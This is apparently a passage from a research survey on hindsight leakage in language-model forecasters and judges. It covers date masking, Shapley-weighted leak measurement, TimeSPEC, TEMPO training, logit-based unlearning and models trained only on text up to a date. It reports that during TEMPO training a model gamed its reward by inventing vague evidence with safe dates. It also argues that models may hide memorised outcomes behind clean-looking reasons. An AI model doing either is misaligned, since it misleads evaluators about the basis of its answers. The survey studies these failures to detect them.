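For 13 of the 15 models, the other context made no significant difference once the date was present. One exception was GPT-5.4-mini, whose gap was 33.8 points wider in the dated version than in the masked one. The date accounted for 14.4 of those points and the other context for 19.4, or 57%. Anyone running a test with only a dated and a masked version would have found the same total and probably attributed all of it to the date.

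Jia added this comparison after seeing the results, but the effect is so large that it probably isn't an accident of testing 15 models. The exact split is less certain, because he didn't test a version that kept the context and removed only the date. If either clue alone is enough to identify the period, deleting only the date could leave much more than 57% of the effect. The emergency cases in which the diagnosis remained easy to guess after researchers deleted its name also suggest that the remaining clues can be enough.

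#### Recovery, recall and use

A model could undo the masking by working out the date from the figures. When asked, GPT-5.5 named the right year every time, and three other models did so for at least 95% of the months. Unemployment, inflation and interest rates together identify a period almost as well as a date does. Yet GPT-5.5's answers changed when Jia added the date, so it apparently does not always work out the period unless asked.

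Conversely, two models had trouble working out the date themselves but reacted strongly once they were shown it. Qwen3.6-27B named the right year for only 9% of months, but its trigger effect was 19.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 named the right year for 20% and had the largest transplant effect of any model.

In Jia's monthly recall test, Llama 3.1 70B claimed to remember the market's direction in 85% of its answers, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 81%, but neither model's hypotheses changed significantly when the date appeared. An organiser who tests only whether a judge can date a file, or only whether it remembers the outcome, could therefore be wrong about whether the memory affects its grades.

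A model can date a period correctly by extending a trend, so a correct date does not prove that it remembers the period. One model identified the year for 11 of 16 months after December 2024. It remembered some of those 16 months, but it also identified the year for three of the eight that it could not recall at all.

#### The same model at a different precision

Companies that run language models often round the weights to save memory, so the same model can exist at several levels of numerical precision. Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at three levels.

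| Bits per weight | Trigger effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.2 points | 6.6 to 28.0 |
| 8 | 19.3 | 10.8 to 28.5 |
| 16 | 5.6 | −2.3 to 13.4 |

The trigger effect nearly disappeared at 16 bits, mostly because the gap in the masked version rose from −3.5 points at 8 bits to 6.6, while the gap with the date hardly moved. The more precise model may have recognised crisis months from the figures alone, in which case the effect shrank because the masking worked less well, and not because the model used less hindsight. The evidence is thin, since the interval for the masked gap at 16 bits runs from 0.1 to 12.9 and the two runs at that precision differed a good deal. Still, an organiser who tests a masked file at one precision should not assume that the result holds at another.

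### Masking a decision for a judge

None of these experiments asked a model to grade a decision. In Jia's main task, models generated hypotheses about the stock market, and he recorded only the direction of each hypothesis. In a smaller test on government bond yields, with three models and 65 months, the trigger effect was significant for all three models and the transplant effect for two. The reaction to dates is therefore not limited to stocks, but whether it changes the mark a model gives a business plan or a diagnosis remains untested.

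Masking also leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, so one missed clue can make the model recall it. And a judge may need the details that identify the case. To grade the January 2020 plan to open a chain of restaurants, it has to know about local rents, wages and competitors, and whether a bank would have lent to such a company at the time. Without those details it can do little more than check the arithmetic. If the file includes the first reports of a new virus in Wuhan, keeping them lets any current model recognise what happened next. But removing them hides the only warning the managers had, and a fair judge should ask whether the managers took it seriously.

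The organiser can avoid some of this damage by replacing identifying details with descriptions instead of deleting them. A company's name can become "a profitable regional chain with about 40 branches", and a date can become an interval such as "three months after the loan". Ratios and growth rates often convey the same meaning as exact sums and are harder to recognise. Nobody has tested how much of the lost information such descriptions restore, but the organiser could find out with Wu and colleagues' method, by applying the same masking to similar decisions made after the judge's release and comparing the grades with and without it. The judge's training data cannot include the outcomes of those cases, so any consistent difference must come from the masking.

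## Checking a judge's reasons and retraining it to keep to a date

If a judge recognises a case despite the masking, its written reasons may show it. A judge that faults the January 2020 restaurant plan for ignoring lockdowns has used later knowledge. Some researchers build programs to detect such statements or train models to stop making them. Others adjust the probabilities a model uses to pick each word.

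### How much of an answer rests on leaked claims

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measures how much a model's stated reasons depend on later knowledge. The method uses a language model to split the reasons into single claims, then estimates the earliest date on which the public could have known each one. A claim is a leak if that date is later than the decision time, t.

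Some leaked claims decide the answer and others hardly matter, so the method weights each claim by its influence. The program asks the model for its answer again and again, each time with a different subset of the claims in the prompt. The average change when claim i joins the others is its *Shapley value*, a measure that game theorists devised for dividing a joint gain among players:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

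Here n is the number of claims, S runs through every subset that lacks claim i, |S| is the number of claims in it, and v(S) is the model's answer when it sees only those claims, measured from a baseline. The factorials give equal weight to every order in which the claims could arrive. The leaked share of the influence is then

leaked share = Σᵢ (|φᵢ| × ℓᵢ) / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i is a leak and 0 if it is not.

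Suppose a model gives a merger a probability of 0.5 with no claims, 0.8 with a leaked claim, 0.6 with a clean one and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Leaked claim adds | Clean claim adds |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked claim first | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| Clean claim first | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The leaked share is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, although only half of the claims are leaks.

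The number of subsets doubles with every extra claim, so 20 claims would take over a million requests. Zhang and colleagues try every subset when there are up to eight claims, and sample at most 1,200 subsets when there are more.

A language model first sorts the claims into nine categories to help date them. Definitions and stable facts always pass, and the outcome and its consequences always count as leaks. The program checks the dates of the rest and searches the web when a stated date looks wrong. One question, set on 1 September 2018, was whether Elon Musk would be punished for his tweet about buying out Tesla. Four of the model's seven claims were about his settlement with the American financial regulator. The model had dated three of these to late August, but a search corrected the date to 29 September. Together, the four claims carried 46% of the influence.

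However, the program can sort incorrectly. In the same example, it filed Musk's tweet of 7 August under timeless definitions and so never checked its date. The tweet contained no later knowledge, but a later event misfiled the same way would also have passed.

A more serious problem is that the model that wrote the reasons also scores the subsets, and it sees the question each time. If it has memorized the outcome, it can use that even when the prompt contains no claims. Suppose it gives the merger 0.90 from memory alone and 0.92 after reading one clean claim. The clean claim then has all of the measured influence, so the leaked share is 0%, although nearly the whole answer came from memory. The prompts that Zhang and colleagues print for this step contain neither a date nor an instruction to rely only on the claims.

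### TimeSPEC

Zhang and colleagues also built a forecasting system, TimeSPEC, that removes leaked claims before the final answer. It has five steps:

1. The model searches the web with a date limit and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A supervisor, which is another language model with a search tool, splits the reasons into claims and dates them.
3. If any claim leaks, the first model runs different searches and writes a new draft.
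4. The supervisor checks the new claims.
5. The first model makes a final forecast from the question and the claims that passed.

The main test used 1,942 yes-or-no questions that resolved before the cutoffs of all three models. Zhang and colleagues compared TimeSPEC with a bare date instruction, with a claim check but no search, and with a date-limited search but no claim check. Each cell gives the leaked share, then the Brier score.

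| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| With claim check | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| With search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC (both) | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

Searching improved the forecasts but brought in leaks. Adding the claim check to the search cut the leaked share by 83 to 89% and made the Brier score worse by 0.003 to 0.015. For Claude Sonnet 4, the whole system's forecasts were no better than those made with the date instruction alone.

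Another 827 questions resolved after all three cutoffs, so their answers could not have been in the models' training data. Without search, the leaked share was at most 0.6%, which suggests that the measure rarely counts a leak where there is none. With search, the share was 17 to 19%, and all of those leaks must have come from web pages. TimeSPEC lowered that share to between 2.7 and 4.2%.

These figures probably overstate TimeSPEC's performance, because the supervisor and the final measurement use the same categories and the same instructions for dating claims. If the supervisor misses a leak, the measurement is likely to miss it too.

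Without search, the claim check removed more than two-thirds of Qwen's measured leakage, yet Qwen's Brier score got only slightly worse, and the other two models' scores hardly changed. The leaked claims may have contributed little to the forecasts, or the models may have kept using the same knowledge without writing it down, as we would expect from the tests of simulated ignorance. Brier scores for the 827 later questions could help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report only leakage for those questions.

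#### What it costs by task

The loss of accuracy varies by task. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B rank groups of five companies by their share returns in the six months from December 2019, estimate the annual pay in 137 basketball contracts, and predict the outcomes of 100 American court cases. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Ranking the companies at random would score 0.5 on average, and answering 50% for every court case would score 0.75.

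| Score, with leaked share in brackets | Shares | Salaries | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.815 (11.7%) |
| With search | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) |
| TimeSPEC | 0.613 (12.2%) | 0.695 (12.8%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

Compared with search alone, TimeSPEC lost 0.194 on salaries, 0.111 on shares and 0.017 on court cases. Lawyers' arguments and earlier rulings are available before a judgment, so a court forecast needs little later knowledge. The loss is largest for salaries in Zhang and colleagues' own figures, although they say it is largest for shares.

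In one of the paper's own examples, TimeSPEC seems to have lost valid evidence as well as leaked information, although the paper treats the whole loss as false skill that the system rightly removed. Predicting as of 23 June 2019, a week before the basketball player Kevin Durant agreed to a contract worth $41.06 million a year, TimeSPEC put his pay at $29.5 million. The other three versions came within 0.2% of the right figure, but all had used a leaked claim about the contract. The version with only a date instruction had also listed a claim that was not leaked, that league rules capped the pay of a player with his experience at about $39.9 million. Anyone could have started from that cap in June 2019.

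Another example shows how the measure could miss a leak. TimeSPEC ranked five healthcare companies as of 1 December 2019 with a measured leakage of 0%, and put Moderna first, citing the recovery in its shares that year. Moderna did come first, because of its Covid vaccine. Zhang and colleagues consider this a ranking that an analyst could have reached at the time. They may be right, and even a random ranking would put Moderna first one time in five. But a model that remembers the vaccine could pick Moderna and then find a reason from 2019, and the measured leakage would still be 0%.

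Zhang and colleagues write that the last step keeps unchecked memory out of the final answer, but that step controls only what is in the prompt. The later knowledge stays in the model, as they acknowledge in their list of limitations.

### Training a model to respect a date

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* left open whether models would obey a date instruction better after training on such instructions. Zhang and Stadie, two of the three researchers behind TimeSPEC, tried something similar in *TEMPO*. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. They wanted the model to learn which facts it may use for each date without forgetting any, because a fact can be good evidence for one decision and a leak for an earlier one.

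For each training case, the model writes 12 answers, each containing a list of dated evidence, the reasoning and a forecast. Another language model corrects implausible dates, and a program counts the leaked claims, n, in each answer. Training then uses one of two modes.

If any of the 12 answers contains a leak, the whole group is in *leakage mode*, where the main part of the reward is

reward = exp(−0.5 × n)

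A clean answer gets 1, an answer with one leak 0.61 and an answer with two 0.37. Accuracy doesn't count. If all 12 answers are clean, the group is in *performance mode*:

reward = accuracy × citation × evidence × length

The citation factor is the share of the listed evidence that the reasoning cites, with a minimum of 0.2. The evidence factor is the number of listed items divided by 8, and the length factor is the reasoning's word count divided by 120, each capped at 1. An answer with an accuracy of 0.8 that cites six of its eight items in 90 words scores 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.45.

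A better forecast cannot make up for a leak, because a single leak removes the reward for accuracy. If each answer has a 10% chance of containing a leak, all 12 are clean only 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). If the chance is 1%, all 12 are clean 89% of the time, so training automatically shifts toward accuracy as leaks become rare.

Zhang and Stadie added the last three factors because models found ways around simpler rewards. Within 50 steps of the first attempt, the model learned to invent vague evidence with safe dates, and the share of evidence cited in its reasoning fell from 88% to 53%.

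#### Results and the control

They trained two Qwen models on each of the three tasks. The table compares the untrained model, which had only a date instruction, with the trained one. Leakage here is the share of claims that leak, not weighted by influence. The last column gives the untrained model's results on cases that resolved after February 2026.

| Task and model | Leaked claims, untrained | Leaked claims, trained | Score, untrained | Score, trained | Score, newer cases |
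|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, Qwen3-30B | 5.4% | 2.5% | 0.584 | 0.625 | 0.476 |
| Shares, Qwen3.5-35B | 12.7% | 2.4% | 0.690 | 0.630 | 0.497 |
| Salaries, Qwen3-30B | 8.1% | 3.7% | 0.607 | 0.658 | 0.454 |
| Salaries, Qwen3.5-35B | 11.9% | 1.7% | 0.558 | 0.631 | 0.549 |
| Court cases, Qwen3-30B | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.707 |
| Court cases, Qwen3.5-35B | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.675 | 0.741 | 0.647 |

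Leakage fell in all six rows and the score rose in five. The salary result is encouraging because the models trained on American football, baseball and ice hockey contracts but were tested on basketball. TimeSPEC left fewer leaked claims than the trained model in five of the six comparisons, but it needs several requests and about ten searches per case, while the trained model needs one request and no search. Training takes three to eight hours for each model and task.

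On the newer cases, between 0.0 and 0.7% of the untrained models' claims counted as leaks. This is good evidence that the date check rarely flags a model that has no later knowledge, but it doesn't measure how often the check misses later knowledge in a model that has some.

*TEMPO* also uses the newer cases as a baseline for accuracy. The trained models scored 14 to 45% higher on the older test cases than the untrained ones did on the newer cases, and Zhang and Stadie take this as confirmation that the forecasts are genuine. But the two groups of cases differ, and the models may have memorized the outcomes of the older ones. Even the untrained models did better on the older cases in every row. Running the trained models on the newer cases would have been a much better test, because if their advantage disappeared there, it probably came from memorization.

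The reward may encourage hidden use of memory. In performance mode, an answer scores well if its listed evidence is clean and its forecast matches what happened. The outcomes of the training cases were all public before the models' cutoffs, so a model can meet both conditions by remembering the outcome and listing older facts that point to it. In the share rankings, the training cases run from July 2020 to June 2024 but the test starts in December 2019, so training on the later returns can also teach the model which large companies did well after the test date.

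#### A false record with a good date

In one *TEMPO* example, a trained model had to predict the basketball player Patty Mills's pay as of 2 August 2021. It answered $6 million a year, within 1% of the contract he signed eight days later. Zhang and Stadie attribute this accuracy to information from before the cutoff. But several of the model's facts were wrong. It gave his scoring average as 8.3 points instead of 10.8 and listed a 2016 championship that his team did not win. An almost perfect estimate from false evidence could be luck, but we would also expect it from a model that had memorized the contract.

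The date check let these false claims through because it tests when a claim could have become public, not whether it is true. It flagged only the claim that Mills was 33, because he turned 33 nine days after t. Anyone who knew his date of birth could have worked that out in advance.

### Adjusting the probabilities of words

Knowledge of an outcome can affect an answer even when the answer contains no claim about that outcome. *Unlearning* methods try to make a trained model answer as if it had never read certain text. Many change the model's weights, but Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model's weights alone and change its output.

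A language model calculates the probability of each possible next fragment from a score called a *logit*. Merchant and Levy train two small models, a *forget model* on the text that the large model should ignore and a *retain model* on text that it may use. They then calculate

adjusted score = large model's score + α × (retain model's score − forget model's score)

where α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the large model's probability by (retain / forget)^α and rescales the results to add up to 1.

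Suppose the large model has to name the company a buyer will acquire, and the real target is company A. With α = 1, the adjustment works as follows.

| Company | Large model | Forget model | Retain model | Product | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 10% | 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 14% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 45% | 0.30 × 1.8 = 0.54 | 64% |
| C | 10% | 25% | 45% | 0.10 × 1.8 = 0.18 | 21% |

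The forget model scores A much higher than the retain model does, so A drops from first place to last. Where the two small models agree, the large model's answer stays the same. A second version of the method blocks the fragments on which the small models differ most.

#### The tests

Merchant and Levy first tested their method on a standard unlearning benchmark based on news articles. The benchmark includes a model that other researchers had retrained without the articles, which shows how a model that had never seen them would answer. By this standard, the method did as well as or better than earlier ones. Even small models that only count three-word sequences worked well for removing memorised wording, though they did slightly worse on questions about the content.

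The second test used 41 large American mergers that Google's Gemma 3 27B had memorised. The prompt set the date at the end of the year before the merger and asked which two or three companies the buyer might consider. Merchant and Levy marked half the deals to be forgotten and the other half to be kept, then swapped the halves. The adjusted model named the real targets significantly less often for the deals it was meant to forget. It kept nearly all of its general ability, scoring 77.6% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 77.9% before the adjustment. The version that bars fragments scored 75.1%.

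This test examines the answers themselves, so it can detect a leak even when the judge's stated reasons show no later knowledge. But it doesn't compare the results with those of a model trained only on earlier data. A good analyst might have guessed some of these targets in advance, so a method that makes them all less likely would also suppress good guesses. The judge could then treat a foreseeable merger as a surprise.

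In a third test, the model picked two shares from each of several industries. Merchant and Levy had it forget two airlines' results from 2014 to 2016 but keep those from 2022 to 2024, and its choices changed. A backtest has to do the opposite, removing the recent years and keeping the older ones.

The tests did not cover removing all knowledge from after a given date. For the mergers, Merchant and Levy trained the small models on questions and answers about particular deals, and they left out deals that the small model already knew well. To make a judge forget the pandemic, an organiser would need text on its effects on rents, wages, travel, supply and much else. According to *TEMPO*, a 2025 study of unlearning by Wang, Zhang and others found that models can rebuild erased facts from related ones. A judge that had lost the word "pandemic" could still know that most restaurants did very badly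 in 2020. Each decision date would also need its own pair of small models, though these take far less computing to train than a large one.

The method is also sensitive to format. If the large model writes a company's name after "1." and the small models would usually put a ticker symbol there, the difference between their scores is mostly noise. Merchant and Levy had this problem and retrained their small models on the large model's answers.

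*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes a related method, FINCAD, that does without the small models. It runs the same model once with the case and once with a prompt designed to bring out its memory of the outcome, then calculates

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the case − α × score with the memory prompt

The strength, α, varies by company and date. If the memory prompt also brings out facts that people knew at t, the subtraction will weaken those too.

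### Using these methods on a judge

An organiser's choice depends partly on what the developer allows.

| Method | Access it needs | What its developers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked share of claims | Many ordinary requests to the model | Reasons, with Brier scores alongside |
| TimeSPEC | Ordinary requests and a search service | Reasons and accuracy |
| TEMPO | Weights that the organiser can retrain, and past cases with outcomes | Reasons and accuracy |
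| Merchant and Levy's adjustment | The score of every possible next fragment, and small models that divide text into the same fragments | Answers only |

Claim checks therefore work with closed models, while retraining and adjusting scores usually require an open one. Merchant and Levy's adjustment also takes about 30% more computation per answer when a model with 27 billion weights is combined with two small ones of 4 billion each. They think the simplest solution is to train a new model only on old text, but consider this too expensive for a model of the highest quality.

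All of these researchers tested forecasts or factual answers. A grade is harder to check because it has no answer key. If a judge remembers the pandemic and therefore marks the restaurant plan down for its small cash reserves, but mentions only the reserves, the leaked share would be 0%, and a reward like TEMPO's would not penalize the judge.

To test whether a method reduces hindsight in a judge's grades, an organiser needs a second judge that cannot know the outcomes, ideally an earlier version of the same model. Both judges should grade the same plans, first without the method and then with it. If the newer judge grades failed plans more harshly than the earlier one does, and the method removes that difference, the method has probably reduced the newer judge's hindsight. If the difference remains but the newer judge's reasons show no later knowledge, the method has changed only the written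 reasons.

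## Models trained only on text up to a date

Masking, date instructions and the retraining methods all leave later knowledge in the judge's weights. A *dated model* never acquires it, because its developers train it only on text from before a chosen date. If that text ends in December 2019, no prompt can make the model recall the pandemic when it grades the January 2020 plan to open a chain of restaurants. The organiser can therefore give the judge the real names and dates that masking would remove.

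The file still has to exclude later documents and cover the time between the end of the training text and the decision. The modern series have one model per year. Judging a plan from October 2019 would require the 2018 model, because the 2019 model was also trained on news from November and December. The file would then have to supply about nine months of news.

### Dating the training text

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built two series of models, each with one model for every year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoBERT fills in missing words and turns text into numbers for other programs, while ChronoGPT writes text. The first model in each series was trained on 7 billion tokens of web pages, news and scientific papers from before 2000. That is very little text, so ChronoBERT's training went through it dozens of times. Each later model is the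 previous year's model trained further on newer text. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), the same team trained a larger ChronoGPT to follow instructions.

For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the year in which Common Crawl copied them. Each model took about 2,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre processor, or about 24,000 hours for all twelve. Training from scratch takes more computation than continuing from the previous year's model, but it gives every model the same amount of training. A difference between two models is then more likely to come from their training text.

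Both teams used a recent classifier to select educational pages. Such a classifier could favour old pages on subjects that became important later, as today's search engines do. Neither team measured this effect, which probably matters far less than including a page that states an outcome.

Other developers use much earlier cutoffs. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, for about $104 in rented computing. Talkie-1930, by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, has a 1930 cutoff. These models are unsuited to judging a modern business plan, but their developers and users have looked hard for leaks of later knowledge.

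| Model | Weights | Training text ends | Tokens read in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT | 149 million | Yearly, 1999 to 2024 | 460 to 525 billion |
| ChronoGPT, early version | 124 million | Yearly, 1999 to 2024 | 21 billion for the 1999 model |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | About 1.5 billion | Yearly, 1999 to 2024 | About 70 billion |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | Yearly, 2013 to 2024 | About 100 billion each |
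| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 140 billion |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 and 349 million | 1918 | 13 billion each |

ChronoGPT-Instruct has about 1.5 billion weights, based on He and colleagues' remark that a Qwen model with 1.8 billion is 20% larger. It can be unclear whether a model's training data includes the year in its name. Yan and colleagues mostly treat 2024 as the last year of data for their newest model, but in one place they describe that data as coming from before 2024. It is safest to use a model labelled at least one year before the decision, which for the restaurant plan means 2019.

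### Teaching the model to follow instructions

After pretraining, a model can only continue a text. Developers teach it to answer requests or apply a marking scheme by training it further on example requests with good answers, which is called *instruction tuning*. People today or current language models usually write these examples, so this step can give the model the later knowledge that developers kept out of pretraining.

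For ChronoGPT-Instruct, He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check existing examples for anything that people could not have known before 2000, or that became important only later. They kept about 425,000 examples that GPT-4.1 passed with full confidence, and used the same ones for every year's model. GPT-3 had written about 67,000 of them. Luo and colleagues object to this kind of filtering because the remaining answers still reflect modern ways of writing and thinking, even if they mention no modern facts.

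Luo and colleagues instead required every word and number in an answer to appear in a source text from before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people reviewed them. The 1913 model then learned from these examples to write questions for about 288,000 more answers. Yan and colleagues applied a similar rule to both questions and answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote about 60,000 pairs for each year from that year's documents, and a program rejected any pair containing a word that was in neither the document nor the short list.

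This rule keeps out the names of things that did not exist yet, but it checks words, not meaning. If an article from 2007 contains the words "Lehman", "bank", "housing", "losses" and "fail", a modern model could write "Which bank will fail because of housing losses? Lehman", and every word would pass. Such pairs may be rare, since the model's task was to convert the document. Still, Yan and colleagues state that the pairs contain nothing beyond the source document, which the check cannot guarantee.

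### Testing for leaks

Songrun He and colleagues asked each ChronoBERT model to fill in the name of the president inaugurated after a given election. No model named a future president before his first term. The 2020 model correctly named Donald Trump for 2024, which the researchers attribute to a tendency to name recent or famous presidents. ChronoGPT-Instruct got 67 of 83 presidents right within its training period and none after it. On major events, such as the 2008 crisis and the release of ChatGPT, it got 76 of 80 right within the period and none of 76 after it.

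These tests would catch a large error, such as a year of news filed under the wrong date. They are weak evidence against smaller leaks because they use the same six elections and six events for every model. The models also missed 16 presidents who were in their training text, so a wrong answer does not show that the right answer was absent from that text.

Yan and colleagues used the perplexity method from *Dated Data* on company headlines. The headlines became harder for each model to predict after its cutoff year. As with ordinary models, this test shows where most of the training text ends, but a small amount of later text would barely change the results.

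Luo and colleagues tested recall more widely, asking each model to explain 1,744 events since 1700 from Wikipedia's timelines and give the year of each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers by two standards. The relaxed standard required a correct detail that was not in the question, and the strict one also required the right year.

| Model | Before the cutoff, strict | Before, relaxed | After the cutoff, strict | After, relaxed |
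|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (1875) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The columns for earlier events show how much the test can detect. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no events from after its cutoff, but it also recalled almost none from before it, so its result is not evidence that its training text excludes later material. If TypewriterLM's training text covered later events as thoroughly as earlier ones, the model should have recalled about 72 of the 1,168 later events (6%), but it recalled one. Its training text therefore seems to contain only a little later material.

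#### Old journals with new volumes

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to dates in library catalogues. Their filter used the main date in each record, which is the year of printing for a book but can be the year of the first volume for a journal, so later volumes got through. One leak was the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which probably came from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The other was a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 by an earlier version of the model. It likely came from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which dates from 1789. Luo and colleagues have not yet found the source of another leak, the fact that the International Labour Organization began in 1919.

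Talkie-1930 also leaks later knowledge. According to Luo and colleagues, it could name the American president of 1936, and in one run it described the start of the New Deal in 1933. They expect such problems to get worse with scale, which seems likely because a larger model can remember facts that appear only a few times in its training text.

#### Old works in new translations

Before training, Kocur searched his Polish collection for later material by looking for modern words, publishers' notices and dates after 1918. He removed 3,733 of 298,102 documents, including 418 duplicates. The number of documents containing "Hitler" fell from 331 to zero. Simple rules would have removed too much, because "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, a loan from 1908 ran until 1968, and the scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989 in an encyclopedia.

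The search still missed text that avoids modern words. After training, Kocur checked the catalogue record of every document from Wolne Lektury, a Polish online library that supplied about 0.7% of the collection. The library assigns each work to a literary period by its original, so a new translation of an old novel counts as old. At least 90 documents were certainly later, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. They make up 0.04% of the collection's roughly 23 billion bytes, or about 9 million bytes. Counting every translation or original work by someone who lived past 1918 gives an upper limit of 0.38%, or about 87 million bytes. This limit covers only Wolne Lektury, and Kocur warns that later text may remain in the rest of the collection.

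When text from after the cutoff date leaks into the training data, its subject matters more to a judge than its share of the data. A few later volumes of a trade journal could report exactly how the companies under review fared, whereas a later translation of Proust may contain newer vocabulary but nothing about whether a bank survived.

Kocur also tested the models themselves, using bits per byte:

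bits per byte = −Σᵢ log₂ P(wᵢ) / number of bytes in the text

Like perplexity, this measure is low for text the model predicts well, but it can be compared across models that divide words differently. He scored 14 terms from the period and 14 later ones, each in a sentence written in the style of the time.

| Model | Period terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Wieszcz-XIX, 349 million weights | 0.886 | 3.947 |
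| Bielik, modern Polish, 1.6 billion | 1.390 | 1.263 |
| papuGaPT2, modern Polish, 124 million | 1.502 | 1.222 |

His filter had used some of the later terms to exclude documents, so he repeated the test with 14 later terms it had not used, such as "penicillin" and "radar". The score was almost the same, at 3.997. This is good evidence that modern vocabulary is unfamiliar to the model, though the test could not detect a few late translations.

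Kocur gave the model a sentence to complete about when the Berlin Wall fell, and it answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. A dated model can thus lack information about an event without showing any uncertainty. If a case file mentions a product or law from after the cutoff, the organiser should explain it, because the judge may otherwise invent an explanation.

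### How much later knowledge changes the results

Finance researchers use dated models to measure how much of a forecaster's apparent skill comes from look-ahead bias. Songrun He and colleagues used language models to predict next-day share returns from news headlines between 2008 and July 2023. A simulated investor bought the tenth of shares with the best forecasts and bet against the tenth with the worst. The researchers compared the models by *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided by its standard deviation. ChronoBERT reached 4.80, using for each headline the version from the year before. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights and training text up to December 2023, reached 4.90. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in this task.

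That comparison is not conclusive because the models differ in more than their dates. ChronoBERT processes text in both directions, which may suit this task, while Llama processes it from left to right. ChronoGPT, which also works from left to right, reached only 4.48, significantly below Llama. Later knowledge could have made up for a disadvantage in Llama's design, but so could its much greater size. A comparison within the ChronoBERT series is more convincing. When He and colleagues ran each year's model over the whole period, the models trained on text from later years did about as well as the others.

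The main evidence on the other side comes from Yan and colleagues, who had models label headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares, in 61,290 cases. For each series of models, they compared the model from the year before the headline with the 2024 model. One series was PIT, a dated series of models by Kelly and others, each with 4 billion weights.

| Series | Sharpe ratio, previous year's model | Sharpe ratio, 2024 model |
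|---|---|---|
| PIT, before instruction tuning | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, before instruction tuning | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| ChronoGPT, before instruction tuning | 0.18 | 0.18 |

For the instruction-tuned DatedGPT, the gain is 14%. Yan and colleagues also estimated

next-day return = β₁ × clean rating + β₂ × (2024 rating − clean rating) + other terms

where the clean rating comes from the previous year's model. For this DatedGPT, a rise of one standard deviation in the difference between the ratings went with a return 0.264 percentage points higher, which was highly significant. They attribute this to later knowledge.

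However, β₂ could be positive even if neither model had any later knowledge. Two models will make different mistakes in reading headlines, so adding a second rating improves the forecast. One could test this by replacing the 2024 rating with one from another model without later knowledge, such as the version from two years before the headline, and measuring how much of the effect remains. Without that test, the Sharpe ratios are the better guide. They suggest a real but limited bias, and part of the gain could come from the 2024 model understanding language slightly better.

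With ChronoGPT-Instruct, He and colleagues got a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 for the slightly larger Qwen model and 1.76 for a Llama model twice the size. They conclude that at least 54 to 62% of the larger models' apparent skill does not depend on later knowledge. The rest is some mixture of look-ahead bias and those models' greater ability.

The modest bias in this task may not carry over to grading a famous decision. A model is unlikely to have memorized how thousands of shares moved the day after a headline, but it will have learned that a well-known merger failed. The size of the bias depends on the model and the task, according to He and colleagues.

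### Clean judges and capable judges

A judge also has to understand the case, and these models are comparatively weak. Only 12.6% of the time did evaluators prefer the answers of the 1999 ChronoGPT-Instruct to those of the Qwen model, which was trained on about 31 times as much text. The 2024 version was preferred only 16.8% of the time, so most of the weakness comes from the project's small size rather than the early cutoff. A later cutoff also makes little difference in DatedGPT, whose average over seven standard tests rises only from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 model.

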